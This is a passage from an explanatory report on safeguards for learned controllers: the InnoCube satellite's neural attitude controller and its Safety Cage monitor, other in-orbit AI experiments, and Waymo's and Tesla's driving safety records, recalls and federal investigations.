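The simulator did not include the reaction wheels' faults. After being switched on, each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the three did not always start together. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes failed to respond for several seconds, and then its speed jumped. The speed readings could also be false. In one test, a reading jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute (rpm) while the satellite's attitude did not change. The developers could have added these faults to the simulator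 and retrained the network, but they chose not to, to see how it performed despite them.

The operators also tightened the safety limits after the network was on board and before its first test.

| Quantity | Original training | Limit in the later flights |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | Up to 16,400 rpm | 1,500 rpm on two axes, 700 rpm on the third |
| Change in wheel speed | 336 rpm per second | 100 rpm per second |
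| Rotation of the satellite | No limit | 20 degrees per second on each axis |

For the first flight the wheel limits were even stricter, and the software cut off any command that exceeded them. The network turned the satellite to within 1 degree of its target in 114 seconds and kept it there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the recording. The developers then trained this network, which they call the "base-agent", further under the new limits to produce the "flight-agent". The base-agent is a small network that can only turn this satellite, and is not a base model despite its name.

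### Seven successes out of seven

In December 2025 the flight-agent performed seven manoeuvres within 15 minutes, six of them the same 120-degree turn. A manoeuvre counted as settled once the error stayed below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds. In another session, the network made six turns from different starting attitudes. The standard controller also performed both sets of manoeuvres.

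| Manoeuvres | Network settled | Standard controller settled | Network's average time to settle, in orbit | Same, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated turn | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 66 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Varied turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 87 seconds | 50 seconds |

The last two columns show the gap between simulation and reality. The network reached the accuracy it was trained for but took nearly twice as long as the simulator predicted. The delay did no harm here, but it would matter on a mission with a deadline.

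Nobody had tuned the standard controller for precision, which makes the network's better results less impressive, since a better-tuned controller might have matched them. InnoCube's most demanding original task, pointing a reflector at a ground station, allows an error of 17 degrees. With the threshold relaxed to 2 degrees, the standard controller settled every time and moved the wheels more smoothly than the network did. Djebko and colleagues present the standard controller's results as a reference, not as a test of which controller is better.

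Still, thirteen successes against five is good evidence that this network was more precise than this controller. If the two were equally precise and the runs were independent, the chance that the standard controller would have all eight misses is less than one in a thousand.

The same data say very little about how often the network fails. The rule of three is too rough for such a short run, so it is better to solve the original equation:

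(1 − p)^7 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35.

Seven successes in seven trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about one in three. Adding the six varied turns only lowers that bound to about 21%. Both figures assume independent trials, and manoeuvres flown back to back on the same satellite within a quarter of an hour are not very independent.

The developers also scored the network using the same gyroscope readings it acted on. InnoCube has no star tracker, the instrument that finds a satellite's attitude by photographing stars, so in these tests it worked out its attitude by adding up readings from its gyroscope. An error in those readings would turn the satellite the wrong way and also hide the mistake. The results show that the network followed its instruments to within a degree, which is what the experiment was designed to test, but they don't show where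 the satellite was pointing.

### The Safety Cage

The verification tools built for ACAS Xu might plausibly work on a network this small, although it has 39 inputs instead of five and its neurons follow a smooth curve instead of the simple on-off rule. Djebko and colleagues leave formal verification to future research. For these flights they relied on a guard called the Safety Cage, which follows a design in the European space industry's handbook on machine learning.

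To decide what the cage should prevent, the engineers carried out a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which lists the ways a system can fail, the effects of each failure and how serious they would be. The main danger was spinning faster than about 20 degrees per second, which strains InnoCube's flexible antennas, weakens its radio link and makes it harder to follow the Sun for power. A faulty controller could cause this by driving the wheels too hard or by running the magnetorquers the wrong way for a long time. Switching off the wheels could also cause it, because a wheel passes its momentum to the satellite as it slows down.

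The most important limit is therefore on wheel speed. If the satellite and a wheel both start at rest, conservation of angular momentum gives

satellite's rotation = wheel speed × (wheel's inertia ÷ satellite's inertia).

Based on the published figures, a wheel at 1,500 rpm turns InnoCube at about 12 degrees per second. The satellite turns much more easily around its long axis, where a wheel at 700 rpm produces about 24 degrees per second. The wheel limit on that axis therefore prevents much faster spins but doesn't by itself keep the rate below 20 degrees per second. Without the limit, the wheel's full rated momentum could spin the satellite at about 175 degrees per second.

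The other part of the cage is a monitor that runs in parallel with the controller and compares the satellite's measurements with the limits. It needs no information about how the network computes its outputs. If a measurement exceeds a limit, the monitor disables the controller, and InnoCube enters an idle state in which nothing commands the wheels or magnetorquers. After a set time, the wheels switch off to save power. An operator must reset the system before the next experiment. Unsupervised experiments may last no longer than 15 minutes.

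The cage never had to intervene, which reflects well on the network but means that the flights did not show how the cage handles a real fault. The monitor is a separate software module, but it runs inside the same attitude control system and uses the same sensors as the network, so both could fail from a common cause. For example, a gyroscope that reads too low would give both wrong data. A bad reading could also trigger a needless shutdown, since the false jump of 185 rpm is more than a quarter of the 700 rpm limit.

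### When a spacecraft cannot simply stop

InnoCube can idle for a long time while it waits for an operator because it has solar panels on all four long sides and gains more power than it uses, even while tumbling. A satellite with panels on only one side might drain its battery in the same state.

Such a satellite needs a more active fallback state. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safe mode in which the satellite turns its panels toward the Sun and contacts the ground. But turning toward the Sun requires a controller and working sensors and wheels, so this fallback can fail in ways that idling cannot. If the original fault was a stuck wheel, it may also disrupt the fallback.

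Changing a spacecraft's position is more dangerous than changing its attitude. If a craft approaching a space station shuts off its thrusters, it keeps moving toward the station, and a lander that shuts off its thrusters falls. The guard therefore has to act early, while a safe manoeuvre is still possible, and engineers have to show that the manoeuvre works from any state in which the guard might begin it. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that this greater risk is one reason early experiments with AI control have concentrated on attitude.

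They describe two alternatives to stopping. A guard can hand control to a simpler, trusted controller that is able to finish the mission. Or it can act as a filter, which at every step picks the command u that minimises

(u − u_network)²

among all the commands that keep the spacecraft within its limits. If the network requests a turn at 12 degrees per second and the limit is 10, the filter passes on 10 and the mission continues. To know which commands are safe, however, the filter has to predict how the spacecraft will move, so it depends on a model that could be wrong. InnoCube's cage only has to compare measurements with fixed numbers.

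### Guards that watch without acting

In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite within a single orbit and without human intervention (*AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit*, 2026). The flight also carried a watchdog, which estimates whether the network is entering a situation it can't handle, and guardrails, which are designed to step in when the satellite approaches a safety limit. Both ran in "shadow mode", meaning they calculated their responses but could not carry them out.

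Hobbs and colleagues describe in more detail what appears to be the same flight from the laboratory's research programme. The network had to keep a sensor pointed within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Unlike LeLaR, which commanded the wheels, this network chose attitudes for the satellite to adopt, and a conventional controller carried out the turns. This division leaves the fast part of the job to software that engineers understand well, but a guardrail that can change only the requested attitude can't directly enforce a limit on torque or speed, and it tends to intervene unnecessarily.

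Before the flight, the team ran thousands of basic simulations, ten tests on the satellite's type of processor and eight that added its attitude control hardware. In all of these, the network's commands fed back into a simulated spacecraft, so the engineers could see the effect of a series of decisions. The processor tests exposed a mistake in the attitude calculations and showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. In orbit, the satellite's attitude mostly stayed within 5 degrees of the results of simulations that the team ran after the flight, using the true starting conditions. Nobody can know those conditions precisely in advance, so the match is stronger evidence for the simulator's physics than for its ability to forecast a flight.

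As the Sun drew near the target, the network turned the sensor away and kept it the required distance from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, this took the sensor more than 30 degrees off target. The watchdog, a statistical model that links activity inside the network to later performance, forecast falling performance from about 900 seconds, almost six minutes earlier. That is useful warning, but it comes from one event, and the watchdog's developers had covered this kind of conflict between the Sun and the target in simulation. A situation unlike anything in the training data would be a harder test.

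Shadow mode is a sensible answer to what Hobbs and colleagues call the "trust gap", in which operators won't allow much testing of a system they don't trust, and can't come to trust it without testing. It can reveal false alarms and missed dangers at no risk to the satellite, but it can't show whether an intervention would work, because a real intervention would have changed how the spacecraft moved. They have left the guardrails' results for a later publication.

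### A flying robot on the space station

On 27 May 2025, five months before LeLaR's first flight, the US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned controller in orbit by using it to fly an Astrobee. This cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, uses fans to move around inside the International Space Station. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the controller, a neural network, controlled both position and attitude. The network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons because it had to use less than a megabyte of the robot's memory.

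The researchers did not know whether the robot would be carrying equipment, so they varied its mass in training. They also started with an easy task, a straight half-metre move, and made it harder over 22 levels. In simulation, the network trained this way reached its goal in about 92% of trials, compared with about 10% for one that faced the full range of goals from the start. They then tested the network on a granite table in California, where the robot floats on a cushion of air but can move only in a plane.

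When the robot left its dock on the station, it stopped short of its half-metre target but within the permitted error. In the laboratory's own account, *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space*, Winget (2025) says that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt" in a five-minute window. A controller that fails 8% of the time would probably have succeeded too. If it had a 92% chance of success at each of the four kinds of manoeuvre (undocking, rotating, moving and redocking), it would complete all four 72% of the time.

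Flights like these remain rare. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers and found that the evidence still comes mostly from simulation.

### Checking each command before it runs

Slower decisions leave time for a different safeguard, in which a separate program checks each command before the satellite carries it out. In August 2026, the US defence company Shield AI announced that its Hivemind software had run on a satellite belonging to NOVI Space (Shield AI, 2026). The software managed a group of six satellites, five of them simulated. It decided which images to take and where to point the satellites, and managed their batteries. Over 24 hours, the real satellite carried out 189 of its commands, an average of one every seven or eight minutes. Before each command was carried out, a program from the company Sedaro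 predicted its effects using an onboard model of the spacecraft and approved it.

LeLaR has to issue a command every second, which leaves little time for elaborate predictions, while planning tasks allow much more. The figure of 189 counts only the Hivemind commands that passed the check. Shield AI's announcement doesn't give the number rejected, so the figure doesn't measure Hivemind's reliability.

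### A general-purpose model in orbit

All these controllers are specialised. A general-purpose model has also run on a satellite, though not to steer it. On 16 April 2026, software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text, to interpret pictures on board YAM-9, a satellite owned by Loft Orbital. In *NAVI-Orbital*, Delfa Victoria and colleagues (2026) say they believe this was the first time a model of this kind had worked entirely on board a satellite. Gemma, which had not been retrained for YAM-9's camera, sorted each scene into a category, described it and answered operators' questions.

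Operators can give Gemma a new task by sending it a sentence, whereas teaching a satellite to recognise something new has usually meant writing, testing and uploading new software. This flexibility comes with a higher error rate. In tests on the ground, the system classified 88% of 7,960 images correctly, so it was wrong about one in eight. As of July 2026 it had processed only two live captures in orbit, according to Nield (2026), in *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*. An analyst can tolerate such errors when the system is choosing which pictures to send down first. If it were commanding a reaction wheel once per second, the same error rate would mean a wrong command about every eight seconds.

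### How computing power and radio contact limit the choice

InnoCube's attitude computer runs at 40 megahertz and has 256 kilobytes of working memory. It runs LeLaR's network in 38 milliseconds, well within the one second available. A general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need more than 15,000 times the computer's memory. Better hardware is now reaching orbit. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) cites the satellite Starcloud-1, which carries Nvidia H100 chips of the kind used in data centres. Memory may no longer rule out a large model on such a satellite, but most small satellites have no comparable hardware.

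Radio contact is the other constraint. Operators can reach InnoCube only while it passes over a ground station, for at most about 12 minutes at a time. At an assumed 10 kilobits per second, they could upload a new version of LeLaR in under a minute and a half. The 4-billion-parameter model would take 37 days of continuous transmission, spread over more than 4,400 full passes. A faster link would shorten both uploads, but a small network would still be far easier to correct after launch.

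Contact is also too patchy for operators to override the controller during most of the flight. They can't stop a spin that starts on the far side of the Earth, so the guard and the fallback state have to be on board and work without them. This favours controllers that engineers can test thoroughly beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues note that trained control networks are usually small and fixed, and give the same command whenever they receive the same input, so a ground test can reproduce exactly how the network would respond to a given set of readings. If a task needs a larger model and can wait, the model can stay on the ground, as it did when Claude planned a route for a Mars rover, and people can check its work before transmitting it.

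## Waymo's driverless taxis: a good crash record and repeated failures in unusual scenes

A satellite's surroundings change little from one orbit to the next, so a small neural network can learn to control it. A taxi shares the road with cyclists, construction crews, school buses and police officers, so it needs much larger learned models, which nobody can verify as a whole. Among such systems, the driverless cars of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, have by far the best-documented safety record. They have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable streets. But they have also driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and kept doing so after Waymo changed the software to prevent it.

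### How the cars drive

Each car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Learned models, including a foundation model that Waymo developed for driving, interpret these data. The software predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path, weighing goals that may conflict, such as waiting for a bus and keeping out of its way. Waymo also uses maps and limits on weather and road type to keep the cars within the conditions they are designed for.

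When a scene is hard to interpret, the software can request information from a remote employee. Waymo calls this Remote Assistance and says it helped the service grow safely. The employee gives the car advice, which is a weak form of human override. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels almost 1,000 feet during a ten-second wait for an answer. The software also has to request help, and mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not trigger a request. Cars also share the remote staff, and a single problem can leave many of them needing help at once.

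Waymo tests each new version of its software against set criteria before release and presents its reasoning in a safety case. It later uses crash statistics to check whether that process works.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers designed the comparison. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a version in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million miles. On its safety page, Waymo applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026.

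The human benchmark combines police crash records with estimates of the miles that passenger vehicles drive in the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes, the researchers give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police.

They then count vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's record covers only its own side of such collisions, so the fair comparison is with the rate per vehicle.

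The table gives the results for all cities together. The intervals treat the human rate as exact and the crashes as independent.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

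The largest percentage drop is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell from an expected 93 to 7, and those with cyclists from 65 to 9. The smallest percentage drop is in rear-end crashes, which fell from an expected 169 to 88 and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The comparison ignores fault, so the rear-end count includes crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo.

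The record also seems to be improving. In an example on the safety page, Waymo lists 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. There were 46 more in the later 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. If Waymo counted the same way throughout, the rate has halved, although the mix of cities has also changed.

### How far the comparison holds

The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain because it comes from national data and reporting differs between cities. Without it, the human figure for injury crashes would fall to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%. The researchers make no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

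The count of three serious crashes is less certain. Waymo uses police reports to identify serious crashes, and doesn't count a crash as serious if it can't get the report in time. If it had missed three serious crashes this way, the actual reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car can beat it without matching a careful driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober drivers cover. It also cites research with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in cars of recent model years. That comparison addresses the objection that Waymo's cars are newer, but the human drivers in it can still include people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

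The trips Waymo's cars make empty, with nobody inside to injure, can't explain much of the difference in injuries. The comparison counts injuries to anyone involved. Airbags also deploy whether or not the car has a passenger, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

The adjustment for location doesn't account for time of day. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results don't apply to winter driving elsewhere. Waymo has an interest in the outcome, but it must report its crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. None of these weaknesses seems large enough to account for a reduction of about 80%, but they make the exact percentage less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

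The 271.3 million miles also combine many software versions, because separating them by version would leave too few crashes to compare. The result therefore covers several years of service and isn't enough to certify the version now on the road.

### Too few miles to measure deaths

At the latest national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 2.8 deaths over Waymo's distance:

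271.3 million × (1.02 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 2.8.

This is a rough figure. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against national benchmarks because risk varies so much by place. Counting vehicles in crashes, as Waymo's own comparison does, would also raise the number somewhat.

So few deaths are expected over this distance that chance largely determines the count. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would show only that the rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have at most one death about 24% of the time, while a fleet five times as safe would have at least one about 42% of the time. A single death would therefore be weak evidence either way.

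Waymo accepts this and publishes no separate result for deaths. It points instead to causes of death that its cars should avoid, such as speeding and drunk driving, and to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The small number of serious injuries also suggests that deaths will be rare, if deaths fall along with serious injuries. They might not in a setting the comparison leaves out, such as a freeway with construction crews at work.

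### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. A federal investigation began on 17 October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to do so, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car had come from a side street and passed in front of the bus.

More cases soon emerged in Austin, Texas, where the school district documented 19. In one, a car drove past while a pupil was still in the road, according to the district's letter (Michigan Public, 2025). The district wanted Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. In an email of 24 November, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

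Waymo traced the behaviour to a software update dated 20 August 2025, according to its December recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

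In these cases, the cars had recognised the bus and begun to stop. The fault came from combining an existing feature with a new prediction method, so testing either one alone could have missed it. The fault also fits Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a software change can introduce a fault of any size.

A guard against collisions would not have caught the fault either. According to the filing, the functions that detect people and avoid collisions kept working as the cars passed the buses, and no collision occurred. The law requires drivers to wait even when the road looks clear, because a child may step out from behind the bus. A guard that enforced this rule would have to recognise a bus with its lights flashing, which requires learned perception.

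The first known case of the fault happened on 22 September. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October, tested it and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. Waymo owns the cars and had already updated them when it filed the recall on 10 December, so the recall was a formality.

But the violations continued. The Austin district counted five in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and the reported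 incidents include six violations in Atlanta.

The weekly rate of incidents may well have fallen after the repair, even though most of the incidents came later, because only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the completed update, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. Some later incidents may also have had different causes, which is one of the things NHTSA wants to find out. But a complete repair should have left very few cases, and the query shows that NHTSA is not satisfied that this one did.

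Other investigations continue. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own school bus inquiry in January 2026, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026). That month, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

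### Floods and closed freeway lanes

In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). As a temporary remedy while it worked on the software, Waymo tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA.

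Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo recorded six cases in Phoenix of cars driving past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the service detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area.

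In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May cases to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also added ways for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

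Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents. Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce how often its cars came across such lanes, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, citing the recall filing). Changes in April, June and November each failed to end the problem.

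At about the same time, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to get past a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

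On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which it had no final fix. The other concerned intersections where a police officer or another person directs traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

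Reports differ on how many vehicles these two recalls cover. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 for each. That is apparently the whole driverless fleet, including vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. Another report gave 3,871, but that figure is from the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
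|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moving off while a school bus still has its lights flashing or stop arm out | 3,067 | Software update; NHTSA is now reviewing it |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | 3,791 | At first, tighter weather limits and new maps |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final fix in development |
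| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for hand signals | 4,488 | Software update |

### Why the average hides these failures

The crash record and the recalls are compatible, partly because the crash statistics leave out failures that cause no collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed lanes in the November recall. The statistics also exclude freeways, so a freeway crash would not appear in them.

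Rare scenes would have little effect on the average even if they did lead to crashes. Suppose a certain kind of scene takes up one mile in every 100,000, and that in it a Waymo is 100 times as likely as the average human driver to have an injury crash. Elsewhere its rate is 0.18 of the human rate. The overall rate, as a share of the human one, is then

0.99999 × 0.18 + 0.00001 × 100 ≈ 0.181.

The reduction would fall from 82% to 81.9%. Over 271.3 million miles, the cars would drive only about 2,700 miles in such scenes and have about one injury crash there, so nobody could detect the danger from the total.

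Waymo argues that cars driving millions of miles a week regularly encounter hard situations, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, and that their crash rate would be much higher if they couldn't handle them. This is convincing for common hard situations, because a large fleet encounters them often enough for engineers to collect examples, train the system on them and measure the result. The argument is much weaker for an arrangement of cones, signs and police cars that a vehicle may never have encountered.

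This is distribution shift, which can cause failures even when the software recognises what is in front of it. The cars that passed school buses had recognised them, and the flood recall concerned lanes that the software had detected were flooded, but in both cases it responded wrongly. In ordinary traffic, a car seldom has to choose between keeping out of a bus's way and waiting for it, so software that prioritises the wrong one can go millions of miles before the error shows. Training data with plenty of buses may still contain few examples of that choice.

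The failures also come in groups. Of the 24 entries into closed lanes and construction zones that Waymo reported between April and November, at least 12 happened on two days, five in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, all those that follow can make the same mistake, whereas a human driver may read the cones correctly even if the previous driver did not. This is a common-cause failure, and it makes a rare scene more dangerous than it would be if the cars made errors independently.

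### Showing that a repair works

A developer can replay a recorded incident in simulation and check that the new software stops the car. This shows that the update handles that incident, but not that it will handle a similar scene with a different layout, such as roadworks with the cones placed elsewhere. Waymo reported successful validation before it installed the school bus update, but NHTSA is asking whether the update was adequate because more incidents followed.

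Even for one type of scene, showing that an update works takes a lot of evidence. Suppose that cars wrongly enter one in every 500 closed lanes they encounter, and that an update is meant to cut this to one in 5,000. By the rule of three, the company needs 15,000 encounters without a wrong entry to show with 95% confidence that the update has met this target. A hundred cars passing the same cones on one night provide much less evidence than encounters with a hundred different closures.

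Narrowing the operating domain is much easier to verify. A map shows whether a road is a freeway, so a simple rule can keep the cars off it without requiring them to interpret cones. The rule removes the hazard by ending freeway service, and this approach works only for conditions that a car or its operator can identify in advance. Waymo can't exclude every street where a school bus might stop or an officer might start directing traffic.

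California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED. The order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo can't gather that evidence on the state's freeways. Unless it tests on freeways in other states, it will have to rely on simulation and closed tracks, where the cars encounter only the closures that engineers have thought to set up.

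## Tesla and Cruise: when a person or an emergency stop is the safeguard

Waymo designs its cars to drive with nobody watching, and its remote staff only advise them. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to private owners, and it relies on the person in the driver's seat. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, using only cameras to see the road, and the driver has to watch throughout and take over when it makes a mistake. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. A driverless taxi is Level 4, which means it has to reach a safe stop without relying on a person. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along the road while trying to reach a safe stop.

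### How much time a driver has

At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 60 metres before touching the brake. If the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, as a car might on a dry road, the total stopping distance is

30 × 2 + 30² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 60 + 64 = 124 metres.

At full speed the car covers that distance in just over four seconds. A driver who notices a stationary obstacle three seconds before reaching it will still hit it at about 49 miles per hour.

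Two seconds is quick for someone who has not been driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people in a simulator take back control when the car requested it, with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when using a handheld device.

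Most of these experiments measure how people respond to a request. When the software doesn't detect its own mistake, it makes no request, and the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

### Why people supervise badly

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to monitor the automation and handle whatever it can't. Even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching for something that hardly ever happens. Skills also fade without practice, so the operator is least prepared when taking over, after something unusual has already gone wrong. The operator also needs time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that some plant operators came to the control room 15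 to 30 minutes before their shift for this reason, but a driver has only a few seconds.

Her argument implies that better software can make supervision worse. Suppose FSD made a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and drivers caught 99% of these mistakes, leaving one crash per million miles. If the software then made a tenth as many mistakes, but drivers relaxed and caught only 90% of them, the crash rate would stay the same. These numbers are invented, but they show that the software's error rate alone isn't enough to work out how safe a supervised car is.

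Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to respond to a stationary car or a bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, although the researchers had explained the system's limits and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. They had apparently expected the car to avoid the obstacle, a misunderstanding that an eye-tracking camera can't detect.

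### What federal investigators found

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane with FSD on. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, which describe 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car entered an intersection against a red light. At least some of these cars seem to have stopped completely before driving into the intersection.

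A driver has little chance of correcting such a move. A car that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared covers 4 metres in the two seconds a driver takes to react, which may already put it in the path of cross traffic. NHTSA is therefore investigating whether FSD's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision", that is, leave even an attentive driver no time to prevent them. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since dealt with the problem.

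Another investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. Tesla began removing radar from its system in 2021 and added software to detect when the cameras can't see well and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software either missed the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. Without radar, the system relies on the same cameras to drive and to detect poor visibility, so glare can make both fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The driver is then the only safeguard and gets no warning.

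NHTSA told Tesla in a letter that July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers in these crashes may not have known that they had to intervene or that the cameras were performing poorly. The agency also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Given the research on takeover requests, drivers probably respond more slowly to a silent alert.

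The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they exaggerate what FSD can do. When someone asked whether they could text while using it, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Tesla posted that FSD could drive in "whiteout conditions". Owners who believe such statements have less reason to supervise the car when it most needs supervision.

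### What the crash reports can show

Carmakers must report a crash to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact and someone was hurt or killed, or a vehicle needed towing. Tesla reported 236 such crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total, up from 135 in March, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*. Four were fatal and killed seven people. In one, a Tesla turned left across the path of a motorcycle in Maryland, and three people died. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further cases in November. (Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance system.)

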